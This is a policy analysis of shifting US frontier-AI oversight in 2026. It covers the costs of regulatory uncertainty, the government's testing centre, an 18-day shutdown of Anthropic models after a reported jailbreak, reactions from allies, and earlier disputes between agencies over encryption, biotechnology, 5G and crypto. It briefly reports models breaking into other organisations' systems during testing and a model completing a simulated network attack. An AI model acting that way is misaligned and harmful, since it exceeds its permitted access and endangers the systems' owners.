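Large developers can cope with a lot of uncertainty. They have lawyers who know the officials, cash to survive a late launch, and other products to sell in the meantime. A start-up with one model and enough money for nine months has none of these, and it was probably not among the companies that White House staff briefed in August. It can't know in advance how long a review will take, and if the review takes four of those nine months, the company may have to raise money before it has any sales.

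*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026), a review of existing research, also concludes that uncertainty discourages investment, most consistently among smaller companies. It cites a study of medical devices in which the first device of a new kind spent about a third longer in the American approval process than later ones. The delay shrank when regulators published objective guidance. Frontier models have a similar problem because the first model with a new ability arrives before anyone has decided how to judge it. Anthropic was in that position with Fable 5, and a small company might not have survived it.

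However, most small AI companies don't train frontier models. They build products on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or adapt open ones, so the voluntary reviews don't apply to them and the policy affects them mainly as customers. Some could gain from it, because a business that wants a backup supplier may try one it had never considered.

Investment figures don't show how much policy has hurt smaller AI developers. According to the OECD, very large deals made up about 73 per cent of the value of AI venture investment in 2025, leaving about 27 per cent for all other deals. But training a frontier model is so expensive that investment would have been concentrated in a few large companies under almost any policy.

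### Would binding rules cost more?

Some people in the industry would reply that uncertainty is annoying but strict rules are worse. Some evidence from Europe supports this view. In a survey covered by Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, although 60 per cent had not. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite a study of 61 countries that found companies heavily exposed to European markets lost an average of 8 per cent of their profits after the EU's data-protection law took effect. Small technology companies lost more, while big IT service providers showed no significant decline.

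Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen nevertheless think the evidence that uncertainty does harm is stronger than the evidence that regulation does. It is probably more consistent, but that doesn't show that the harm is greater, and the studies they compare measure different things in different industries. The effects of regulation and uncertainty are also hard to separate. When the data-protection law was new, companies did not know how regulators would apply it, so some of its cost to them came from uncertainty.

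Suppose that, in the earlier example, Congress offered the developer a fixed set of rules in place of the gamble between 160 and 60. A developer that would lose ground by waiting expects to make 10 from the gamble, so it should accept any rules under which the project is worth more than 110. One that can wait without losing ground expects to make 27, so it should hold out for rules under which the project is worth more than about 127. Companies in a close race should therefore be more willing to accept binding rules than companies with time to spare. No developer should prefer the strict rules, under which the project is worth 60 and nobody builds it.

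This fits how the leading developers have behaved. In May, sources at top AI companies told Axios that the companies were cooperating with government testing partly to avoid "more draconian steps". They were willing to make concessions for a tolerable rule and feared a harsh one. That fear gives them a reason not to push Congress too hard for a statute, since they can't be sure what it would contain by the time it passed.

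A law that set a fixed review procedure would be very different from one that limited what developers may build. A mandatory 30-day review, with published grounds for refusal, would delay each launch by a month. That matters in a race, but Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies with the most to lose from delay, had supported the draft order of May 2026, which would have given the government 90 days of early access. The draft was voluntary, so they could have changed their minds later. Still, they thought they could accept a three-month delay, even before they knew that the government could take a model offline in a day.

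## What unpredictable policy costs the public and allied countries

When the rules changed in June, Anthropic could send someone to argue with Lutnick, but a rural hospital that had hoped to use the same models to find security flaws in its software could not. Unpredictable policy could harm outsiders like this hospital if it leaves dangerous models untested or prevents people from finding out what officials decided. It could also drive allied countries away from American AI. The evidence is stronger for some of these harms than for others, and some of what critics blame on unpredictability has other causes.

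### Staff and money for testing

Trump's June order relied on CISA to help design the tests and to help operators such as hospitals. But nearly 1,000 of the agency's employees, almost a third, had quit or lost their jobs since Trump took office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). The Brennan Center says the administration had also forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million.

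CISA has begun to rebuild. In September, about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). They would replace about a quarter of the people who left. In its October strategy, the agency planned a yearlong review of what it can still do (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

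The Commerce Department's testing centre was already small. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that its budget of $10 million a year had not grown since fiscal 2024. A loan from a federal technology fund brings the total to about $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's, while the Associated Press puts it at eight times, a difference the loan probably explains.

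People who want the centre to grow disagree about how much it needs. IFP estimated that even a limited version would cost $26 million a year. The administration asked Congress to increase the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). A House bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the work will eventually require close to $100 million.

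These shortages probably leave more risks untested than any change of policy does, but they are not a form of unpredictability. A government with stable rules could still underfund its testers, and the centre's $10 million has been one of the steadier features of American AI policy. Instability harmed the centre in other ways, including the loss of two directors between April and July 2026. Some officials also thought the June order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

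### Whether the June shutdown made anyone safer

The best evidence that improvised action can be useful is the order against Anthropic, which BIS issued after Amazon's warning without waiting for the agencies' new tests. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials said, the 18 days offline may have prevented a serious attack.

But the government already had a way to test the model. Transformer reported that the centre seems to have tested it only days before the shutdown, and that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. If so, officials improvised even though they had some evidence from their own specialists, and they apparently gave more weight to other people.

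The shutdown also took the models away from defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. Defenders abroad waited four days longer than the American institutions that got Mythos 5 back first. There is no public count of the attacks the shutdown prevented or the software flaws it left unpatched, but both numbers were probably small over 18 days.

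A government can also act quickly under fixed rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a company to stop distributing a medical device immediately, but by law it must first find that the device is likely to cause serious harm, and the company can have a hearing within ten days. Congress could give the testing centre or BIS a similar emergency power over frontier models. Amazon's warning could still have led to a shutdown within a day, but Anthropic would have known what the government had to show.

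### What the testing centre publishes

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, to let testers see what the underlying model could do.

The public has seen few of the results. In late 2024, under Biden, the centre and its British counterpart published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The centre's best-known reports since then concern Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. In 2026, CAISI reported on the abilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

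In June the White House told the centre to stop releasing reports, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That slightly overstates the instruction's effect. In July the centre still published its joint assessment with UK AISI of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In October Scale AI released a test for chemistry risks that it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

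The Kimi K3 assessment shows how useful such a report can be. The testers had the model attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded from this that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had let it in, although the simulation had no active defenders. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, but the written results don't name them, so readers can't tell which American models are much more dangerous in the wrong hands than Kimi K3.

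The centre has also become less open about Chinese models. Under Trump's 2025 AI plan, it was supposed to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points and publish the results where appropriate. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to Lutnick that recent evaluations had left such findings out (Khanna (2026)). The usual security argument for secrecy doesn't apply here because a finding that a chatbot censors certain subjects is hard to misuse, unlike instructions for a cyberattack.

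### What a hospital's security officer could find out

Suppose the security officer of a rural hospital is deciding in December 2026 whether to buy a tool built on a new American frontier model. The tool would scan the hospital's systems for flaws, so it would have access to nearly everything. The officer wants to know whether the government has reviewed the model and what it found.

The officer might not even be able to confirm that a review took place. The order doesn't require anyone to announce a review, and both the framework and the threshold for a "covered" model are secret. The text in the Federal Register provides for sharing assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which leaves out hospitals. In a June letter asking the White House to let the centre publish where possible, Republican senator Ted Budd read the order as letting the NSA director decide when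 even that sharing is appropriate (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

The officer might next check what the developer has published. According to Transformer, Anthropic's report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists several weaknesses that the British institute found but none that the American centre found. California's transparency act requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. An American hospital can therefore learn more about such a model from a British agency and a state law than from the federal government, which wants to override state AI laws.

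A freedom-of-information request would probably not help, because the law exempts classified material and confidential business information, which make up most of what a review would contain. The officer could ask CISA for help getting better tools, as the order intends for rural hospitals. But without the published criteria that the Federation of American Scientists asked for, a hospital can't tell whether it qualifies as a trusted partner. If CISA refused, the hospital would have no legal claim, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

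The same officer has much better information about other equipment. The FDA publishes summaries of its decisions on many devices, such as infusion pumps, along with reports of malfunctions. Hospitals can also influence many of the rules they must follow. When the health department proposed stricter cybersecurity rules for patient records in January 2025, it received more than 4,000 public comments. Nobody could comment on the June letter to Anthropic before it took effect, and only companies the White House chose saw a draft of the testing framework.

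Members of Congress have not had much better access. Budd and Khanna, who belong to different parties and have different concerns, both had to write letters asking about decisions that officials had never explained in public. The Congressional Research Service notes that the centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either, so secrecy about test results began before the policy changes of 2026. A stable programme could be just as secret, but secrecy makes policy changes harder to predict and contest.

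The government could tell the public more without showing attackers how to break into anything. For each completed review, it could publish the model's name, the dates, the general subjects of the tests and whether the reviewers still had objections at the end. That would give the hospital's officer a reason to ask the vendor better questions.

### Polls on government oversight

Polls provide little evidence on whether unstable policy has reduced the public's trust. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, cites polls by Gallup, Pew and Johns Hopkins in which large majorities of Americans worried about AI and supported regulating it. But people can fear AI even when the rules are steady, and can want more regulation without having noticed that the rules keep changing. The May 2026 poll in which most Republican voters favoured government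 safety tests has the same limitation.

In a spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, the Pew Research Center asked people how much they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. Of about 3,600 adults interviewed in the United States, 44 per cent trusted their own country to do this and 47 per cent did not. Across all 25 countries, the median share who trusted the United States was 37 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the European Union.

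Pew asked these questions more than a year before the order against Anthropic, so the order can't explain the low figures for the United States. To find out whether the reversals of 2026 lowered them further, a pollster would have to repeat the questions and compare people who had heard about the reversals with people who had not.

### How allies reacted

Europeans had worried for years that a president might use an American "kill switch" on technology they depended on. Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the order of 12 June confirmed some of their worst fears. The order treated Canada and Britain the same way as China. Four months earlier, Michael Kratsios had told a summit in India that the United States would help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy" in AI.

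G7 leaders happened to be meeting in France the following week. President Emmanuel Macron called the American reaction "strictly nationalist" in some respects, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). He also called the order a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI, so he objected to shutting out allies, not to restricting dangerous models. The leaders discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to the most advanced models, but disclosed few details.

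Governments announced much more than they changed. The table draws mainly on Al Jazeera and Bergen and Nussbaum's *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*.

| Who | What they said or did | Did they change supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| French civil service | The prime minister announced a tool based on models from Mistral, a French developer | It chose a French supplier, but four days is too short to arrange this, so the plan probably came before the order |
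| French domestic intelligence | The prime minister said that the French company ChapsVision would replace the American company Palantir | Not yet. Palantir said its contract, renewed in late 2025 for several years, was still fully in effect |
| Canada | Prime Minister Mark Carney urged countries to "build out and diversify" | He named no new supplier |
| European Commission | A spokesman said that solutions should not discriminate against partners | No |
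| Possible customers of Cohere, a Canadian developer | Cohere reported a "huge" amount of interest | Unknown; enquiries are not contracts |
| German armed forces | Ruled out contracts with Palantir | Yes, but in April, before the order |

None of these is a clear case of a government dropping an American frontier model because of the order. The French decisions come closest, but Palantir sells data-analysis software that the order did not cover. Foreign governments were also investing in their own AI well before June. Kerry counts about 46 countries that have put public money into some 135 such projects.

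The damage from unpredictable policy could still emerge slowly. Cameron Kerry, who was acting secretary of commerce in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance of internet traffic, recalls that distrust lasted long after the Obama administration tightened its surveillance rules. The EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Yet Europeans kept buying from American companies they distrusted, because many thought those companies had the best products. Synergy Research, a market-research firm, estimates that European providers' share of their own cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022.

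Frontier AI may well follow the same pattern as long as American models stay clearly ahead. The comparison is imperfect because Snowden's documents made European customers worry that someone might read their data, but didn't interrupt their services. A bank that loses access to its model overnight has a more urgent problem, and it can respond by keeping a second supplier, which is easier than giving up American models altogether.

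### The programme to export American AI

The order also undercut one of Trump's own projects. In July 2025 he created a programme to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. Companies that take part get faster reviews of their export licences, priority for federal credit and help from American officials abroad. After the June order, Dean Ball told Axios that the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers in the U.S. government". An industry source said foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American products. But Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, thought the order could turn out to be a "one-off".

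Companies still applied to the programme. Applications were due on 30 June, the day Lutnick lifted the controls. In November Commerce selected 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM (IANS, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026) and Salesforce (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Priority with BIS, the programme's main attraction, may even have become more appealing to companies that had just seen BIS cut off a rival's foreign customers in one evening.

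Foreign buyers matter more, but there is less evidence about them. A selected consortium gets government support but no contract, so the November list doesn't show whether anyone abroad wants the packages. Even signed deals would be hard to interpret. The day before the order, *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway.

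Commerce was due to open a second route on 30 November for groups formed around a particular foreign deal, which need to supply only the parts that the deal requires. A government that wants American chips but no longer trusts that it will keep access to American models could use this route to buy the chips and run a French or Canadian model on them. The United States would still make a sale, but a smaller one than the programme was designed for.

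### Whether permanent rules would have been worse

Defenders of the administration can fairly argue that a law might not have served the public or allies any better. If Congress had passed one in May 2026, after Mythos Preview alarmed Washington, it would probably have required developers to test models for hacking ability before release. That would not have prevented the summer's incidents, because the models broke into other organisations' systems while their developers were still testing them. Congress might also have banned foreign access by law, in which case allies would have lost the models for years instead of 18 days.

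Security measures that governments adopt in a hurry can last a long time. American airports began making all passengers take off their shoes for screening in 2006, and the general requirement lasted until 2025. By comparison, an order that Lutnick withdrew in less than three weeks did little lasting damage. Restraint also had benefits. The Congressional Research Service thinks voluntary review may help the government find vulnerabilities earlier, and companies that take part willingly may be more open about a model's weaknesses.

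This is a good argument against writing detailed rules in a panic, but a weaker defence of how the administration has worked, because officials reverse a mistake quickly only when someone powerful notices it and complains. The June order hurt a large company and its customers and angered several heads of government, and all of them protested within days. If reviewers wrongly cleared a dangerous model in a secret process, nobody outside would know to protest. Quick reversals therefore protect the public much better from rules that are too strict than from rules that are too weak.

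## How earlier technology disputes between agencies ended

Lutnick ended the dispute over Fable 5 in 18 days, but he did not settle who should judge the next model or by what standard. Most similar disputes between American agencies over other new technologies lasted for years. The disputes over encryption exports, genetically modified organisms, 5G signals near airports, and digital assets such as bitcoin are useful comparisons because they ended in different ways or haven't ended.

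### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. At the start of the 1990s, the State Department treated most of it as a weapon and consulted the NSA before letting anyone export it. Software companies wanted to put encryption into browsers and email, and the Commerce Department wanted them to be able to sell these products abroad. But the NSA wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and the FBI worried that criminals would use encryption to make its wiretaps useless.

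The argument was largely about the length of encryption keys. From 1992, companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) 40-bit keys, and a computer can try them one by one. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as long to find. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations to break a 40-bit message from Netscape's browser in eight days. Less than two years later, a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

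In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the police decrypt them. Two government offices would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves. The NSA designed the cipher and kept it secret. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how to use the encryption while preventing the police from decrypting calls. Each call carried a block of data that identified the chip to investigators, and the receiving chip checked this block with a code only 16 bits long. Finding a fake block that passed the check took Blaze about 42 minutes on average. Telephones with the chip also sold poorly outside the government.

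Clinton then signed Executive Order 13026 in November 1996, which moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Exporters' cases would now go to a department that wanted them to sell more, but most of the security agencies' policy stayed in place. Clinton gave the Justice Department a part in reviewing licences, and Commerce let companies export 56-bit products for two years only if they promised to build in a way for the police to recover keys.

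Companies adapted in ways that did little to help the agencies. Netscape published a browser with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everyone else. RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company, set up an Australian subsidiary to sell strong encryption products developed there. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, many with keys longer than American companies could export. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, had spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

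By then the administration also faced opposition in Congress and the courts. More than 250 members of the House had cosponsored a bill to free encryption exports, though it never reached a vote. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who argued that requiring a licence to publish encryption code violated the right to free speech. The court later agreed to rehear the case, but the administration relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In January 2000 Commerce issued rules that let companies export retail products with keys of any length to almost every country after a single government review.

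It is hard to say how much each kind of pressure contributed. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau, two computer scientists who had opposed the controls, emphasize the rise of open-source software, which export officials had no practical way to contain. Technical change probably mattered most, since it also explains why so many members of Congress thought the controls were pointless. But the controls were already failing in 1995, and ending them still took a presidential decision four years later.

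The encryption settlement has lasted, although it was only a set of regulations that any later president could have tightened without asking Congress. No president restored the old limits, because foreigners already had strong encryption and American banks and shops depended on it. So a government's promise can be credible without a statute if breaking it would achieve nothing.

Some of the dispute continued because the FBI still wanted access to encrypted data. In 2016 it went to court to make Apple help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Weak encryption also remained in use. In 2015 researchers found that about a third of secure websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick many modern browsers into using them.

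### The 1986 biotechnology framework

In the early 1980s, a scientist who wanted to release a modified organism outdoors could not be sure whose permission was enough. Steven Lindow's team at the University of California had altered a bacterium so that it no longer helped frost form on crops. In 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, approved a field trial. Campaigners led by Jeremy Rifkin sued, and in 1984 a judge stopped the trial because NIH had not properly studied its environmental effects.

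Three agencies had a better claim than NIH to regulate the bacterium. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could treat it as a pesticide, the Department of Agriculture regulated anything that might be a plant pest, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated food and drugs. They also disagreed about the danger. Many EPA officials thought that organisms that could multiply and spread needed special scrutiny, while officials at the FDA and the Department of Agriculture tended to see genetic engineering as an extension of ordinary plant breeding and fermentation.

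The Reagan White House set up a working group in 1984, published its proposal for comment at the end of that year, and issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology in June 1986. Its main principle was that agencies should regulate a product according to its use, regardless of the technique used to produce it. For example, three agencies review maize that makes its own insecticide. The Department of Agriculture checks whether the maize could harm other plants, the EPA whether the insecticide is safe, and the FDA whether people can eat the maize. Where two agencies had similar duties, the framework generally named one to lead.

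Advanced Genetic Sciences, which had licensed the frost bacterium, injected it into trees on the roof of its Oakland building without waiting for permission, and the EPA fined the company in 1986. According to a 2001 New York Times investigation, four Monsanto executives visited Vice President George Bush in late 1986 to ask for regulation, which they hoped would reassure the public. Scientists finally sprayed the bacterium on a strawberry field in April 1987, ten months after the White House issued the framework.

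The 1986 Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology is the best evidence that agencies can settle a dispute over a new technology through coordination. Every president since Reagan has kept its basic division of work, and Congress never had to vote on it. But the framework divided up powers that already existed. The EPA could stop a product under pesticide law, the FDA under food and drug law, and the Department of Agriculture under plant pest laws. A similar document for frontier AI would have much less to divide, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is almost the only agency with the legal power to stop a release.

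The framework also left a lot of work undone. The EPA finished its main rule on modified microorganisms only in 1997, and its rule on plants that produce pesticides only in 2001. In 2000, StarLink, a maize variety the EPA had approved only for animal feed, turned up in taco shells. None of the three agencies had an effective system for keeping it out of human food. The FDA regulated modified animals as if the added DNA were a veterinary drug, and AquaBounty spent about 20 years getting approval for its fast-growing salmon. Gregory Mandel, a law professor, catalogued such problems in *Gaps, Inexperience, Inconsistencies, and Overlaps* (2004).

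Courts kept changing the details. In 2000 a federal judge upheld the FDA's policy of presuming that most genetically modified foods were as safe as ordinary ones. In 2007 another judge stopped farmers from planting modified alfalfa because the Department of Agriculture hadn't fully studied its environmental effects, and three years later the Supreme Court found that the judge had gone too far. In 2020 the department tried to exempt many modified plants that could have been produced by conventional breeding, but in December 2024 a judge in California struck down that rule and the department returned to its old one. Under the framework, it was fairly easy to predict which agencies a company would deal with, but much less easy to predict what they would ask for.

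### 5G signals and aircraft altimeters

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing a faint signal off the ground, and pilots rely on it most when landing in fog. In early 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages civilian use of the airwaves, decided to let telephone companies use frequencies near the altimeters' for 5G. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) feared that the much stronger 5G signals would drown out the altimeters.

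The two agencies disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. According to GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2024), FAA officials said that a telephone company might accept a 1 per cent chance of a short loss of coverage, but that nobody could accept a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic landing. The FAA therefore wanted studies to include the worst conditions in which an altimeter should work. T-Mobile replied that one of these studies did not show harmful interference in any reasonable scenario.

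The FAA was slow to press its case. It paid for research but filed no formal comments before the FCC's decision, according to Connectivity Business News. Brookings' *Hard landing* adds that the FAA bypassed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department office that represents federal users of the airwaves. The research also had problems. In one study, other equipment on the simulated aircraft triggered the interference test before anyone switched on the 5G signal.

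In December 2020, a week before the 5G spectrum auction, the FAA and the Department of Transportation sent NTIA a letter asking it to seek a delay. NTIA never passed the letter to the FCC. Its acting head, Adam Candeub, later said the agency withheld it deliberately because its engineers disagreed with it, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Communication Breakdown*. Leadership turnover had also left NTIA poorly placed to mediate. It had four interim leaders in the 20 months after its last permanent head was fired, according to Brookings' *Did the FAA cry wolf on 5G*. The auction went ahead and raised about $80 billion.

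AT&T and Verizon, which had bought many of the licences, planned to switch on their signals on 5 December 2021 but agreed to a one-month delay. Fortune (2022) points out that the telecom and aviation industries had most of a year to work out which equipment needed upgrading, and didn't do it. In December the FAA banned some landings that depend on altimeters, and at the end of the month an airline trade group threatened to sue the FCC. AT&T and Verizon then accepted a second delay. They switched on 5G in many places on 19 January 2022, but left towers off around some airports.

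This deal became possible once the FAA had data on the companies' transmitters. Stephen Dickson, the FAA's administrator at the time, later told Congress that the agency had spent 2021 trying to get data through other parts of the government. During the delays it went directly to the companies, which supplied the location, power and signal shape of their transmitters. Dickson explained in *Finding the Right Frequency* that the FAA could use those figures to work out which aircraft could land safely on which runways. Until then, it had based its flight restrictions partly on assumptions.

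The short-term dispute ended in July 2023. All 21 licensed companies promised to limit their signals until January 2028, and airlines had to fit better altimeters or filters, according to the FAA's proposed rule *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (January 2026). Operators modified more than 7,500 aircraft. Neither agency had been completely right. By August 2025 the FAA had analysed 625 reports of possible interference and found 118 with no other likely cause, most of which involved wrong readings or false alarms. So the interference was probably real, contrary to the FCC's position. ProPublica reported that the FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, had in effect dismissed the airlines' warnings as a way to get telephone companies to pay for new equipment. But the signal limits and aircraft modifications seem to have prevented the disaster that the FAA feared.

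GAO, the government's auditor, had already found the underlying weakness in another dispute, over signals that could disturb weather satellites. Its *Spectrum Management* (2021) concluded that the FCC and NTIA, whose written agreement was almost 20 years old, had no agreed way to settle disputes their officials couldn't resolve. In August 2022, seven months after the near-crisis at airports, GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2022) reported that the agencies had carried out none of 14 recommendations on planning and coordination. The FCC and NTIA signed a new agreement that month, and in 2023 the White House created a council with a procedure for passing disputes up to senior officials. But in 2026 GAO still listed as open its recommendation that the FCC agree with other agencies on how to design interference studies for international meetings. The altimeter dispute had largely been about the design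 of such studies.

The FCC and the FAA coordinated much better the second time. In July 2025 Congress ordered the FCC to auction, by July 2027, frequencies even closer to those that altimeters use. The two agencies wrote their rules together and issued them in the same week of July 2026. The final version of the FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026) gives airliners until 30 December 2030 to install new altimeters, and telephone companies can switch on the new signals the next day. Most other aircraft have until October 2034. According to an FAA statement (2026), the FCC also limited the signals' power and the height of the towers, and left a gap between the two sets of frequencies.

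The agencies also settled who would pay to replace the altimeters, which the FAA had estimated in January would cost about $4.5 billion. The new licence holders will fund rebates for aircraft owners. In return, the telephone companies got more certainty about when they could start. The FAA reasoned that without its rule, bidders would have doubted they could start on time, given what had happened after the 2020 auction, and might not have bid at all. The government therefore had a direct financial interest in being predictable, which it doesn't have when it reviews a frontier model.

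### Digital assets

The dispute over digital assets is about whether crypto tokens are securities or commodities, since they can resemble either. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities, such as shares, and requires issuers to register and disclose a lot of information. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures contracts on commodities such as wheat and gold, but has only limited powers over direct sales of the commodities themselves.

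Under the test the Supreme Court set in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946), people buy a security when they put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from someone else's efforts. Bitcoin has no company behind it, so both the SEC and the CFTC came to treat it as a commodity. Tokens that a start-up sells to fund its own development are much harder to classify. In early 2023 the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, suggested that nearly every token except bitcoin was a security, while the CFTC told a court that ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, was a commodity.

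Court rulings left it unclear when selling a crypto token breaks securities law. In July 2023 a federal judge in New York ruled that the company Ripple had broken the law when it sold its token to institutions, but not when it sold it to the public on exchanges. Less than three weeks later, another judge in the same courthouse rejected that distinction in a case against a different company.

Crypto companies asked for rules, moved some business abroad and spent money on elections. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, petitioned the SEC in 2022 to write rules for digital assets. The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023 and turned down the petition six months later. By then Coinbase had opened an exchange in Bermuda for foreign customers. Super PACs funded mainly by crypto companies spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections.

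After Trump returned to office, the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025, although neither the securities laws nor Coinbase's main business had changed. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes how crypto regulation can change with control of the White House. The SEC had been aggressive under Gensler, while its new chair, Paul Atkins, had advised the industry. The SEC's relations with the CFTC also improved, and in September 2025 staff from both agencies issued a joint statement on which exchanges could list certain crypto products. But the agencies' agreement depends on who runs them, and a future president could appoint an SEC chair who takes Gensler's approach.

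Congress settled one part of the dispute with the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025. The act covers stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth one dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar in safe assets for every dollar of tokens and publish what they hold each month. Under the act, a stablecoin from an approved issuer is neither a security nor a commodity, and banking regulators do most of the supervising, rather than either of the agencies that had competed for the role. The act passed the Senate by 68 votes to 30. It was easier to pass than a general law partly because it dealt with a narrow product and one main danger, that issuers might not have the assets to back their tokens.

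The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, a bill to set general rules for crypto, has stalled in the Senate. It would divide oversight between the SEC and the CFTC and give the larger share to the CFTC, a far smaller agency. Supporters see the bill as the industry's first clear set of rules, while opponents think the industry wants the CFTC because it would be a weaker regulator. The House passed a version in July 2025, but a motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate on 15 September 2026. The motion needed 60 votes, and the vote was 49 to 50, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026).

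Senator Cynthia Lummis, one of the CLARITY Act's main supporters, has kept trying to get it passed. In November she argued that the bill already closed a loophole Democrats had complained about (Daodu, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026). In early December Patrick Witt, a former White House adviser on crypto, put the chance of reviving parts of it as separate bills below 50 per cent, according to an AI-generated news report (Basis Desk, *Patrick Witt*, 2026). If the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to start again under a Democratic majority.

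### What ended each dispute

| | Encryption exports | Biotechnology | 5G and altimeters | Digital assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who disagreed | NSA and FBI against Commerce and software companies | EPA, FDA and Agriculture, after a court stopped a trial that NIH had approved | FCC against FAA, with NTIA failing to mediate | SEC against CFTC |
| Why | Surveillance or sales | How dangerous modified organisms were, and whose laws covered them | How much risk to accept, and how to measure it | Whether tokens are securities or commodities |
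| How long it lasted | About eight years | About three years | About three years, to July 2023 | More than eight years so far |
| What companies did | Sold weak versions abroad and developed strong ones there | Mostly waited; one ran an illegal test | Bought licences, then delayed and limited their signals | Sued, lobbied, and opened exchanges abroad |
| What ended it | Technical change, then a presidential decision | Coordination led by the White House | A voluntary deal and new equipment | A statute for stablecoins; a change of president for much of the rest |
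| What stayed unsettled | Police access to encrypted data | Gaps between agencies, and what each one requires | Long-term limits, until the joint rules of 2026 | Nearly everything except stablecoins |

Four cases can't show how often each remedy works, especially since they are famous partly because the disputes became so bad. But they do give reason to doubt some simple remedies. The clearest transfer of authority, from State to Commerce in 1996, changed encryption policy very little. A single AI regulator might also change little, since the security agencies could keep their influence over it as they did over Commerce.

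The biotechnology framework and the encryption rules have lasted for decades without a statute. In both cases the losing side got terms it could accept. The NSA kept its chance to examine products before export, and the EPA kept its authority over organisms it thought were risky. The 2025 change in digital asset policy gave much less to supporters of Gensler's approach, so they have a strong reason to reverse it when they can.

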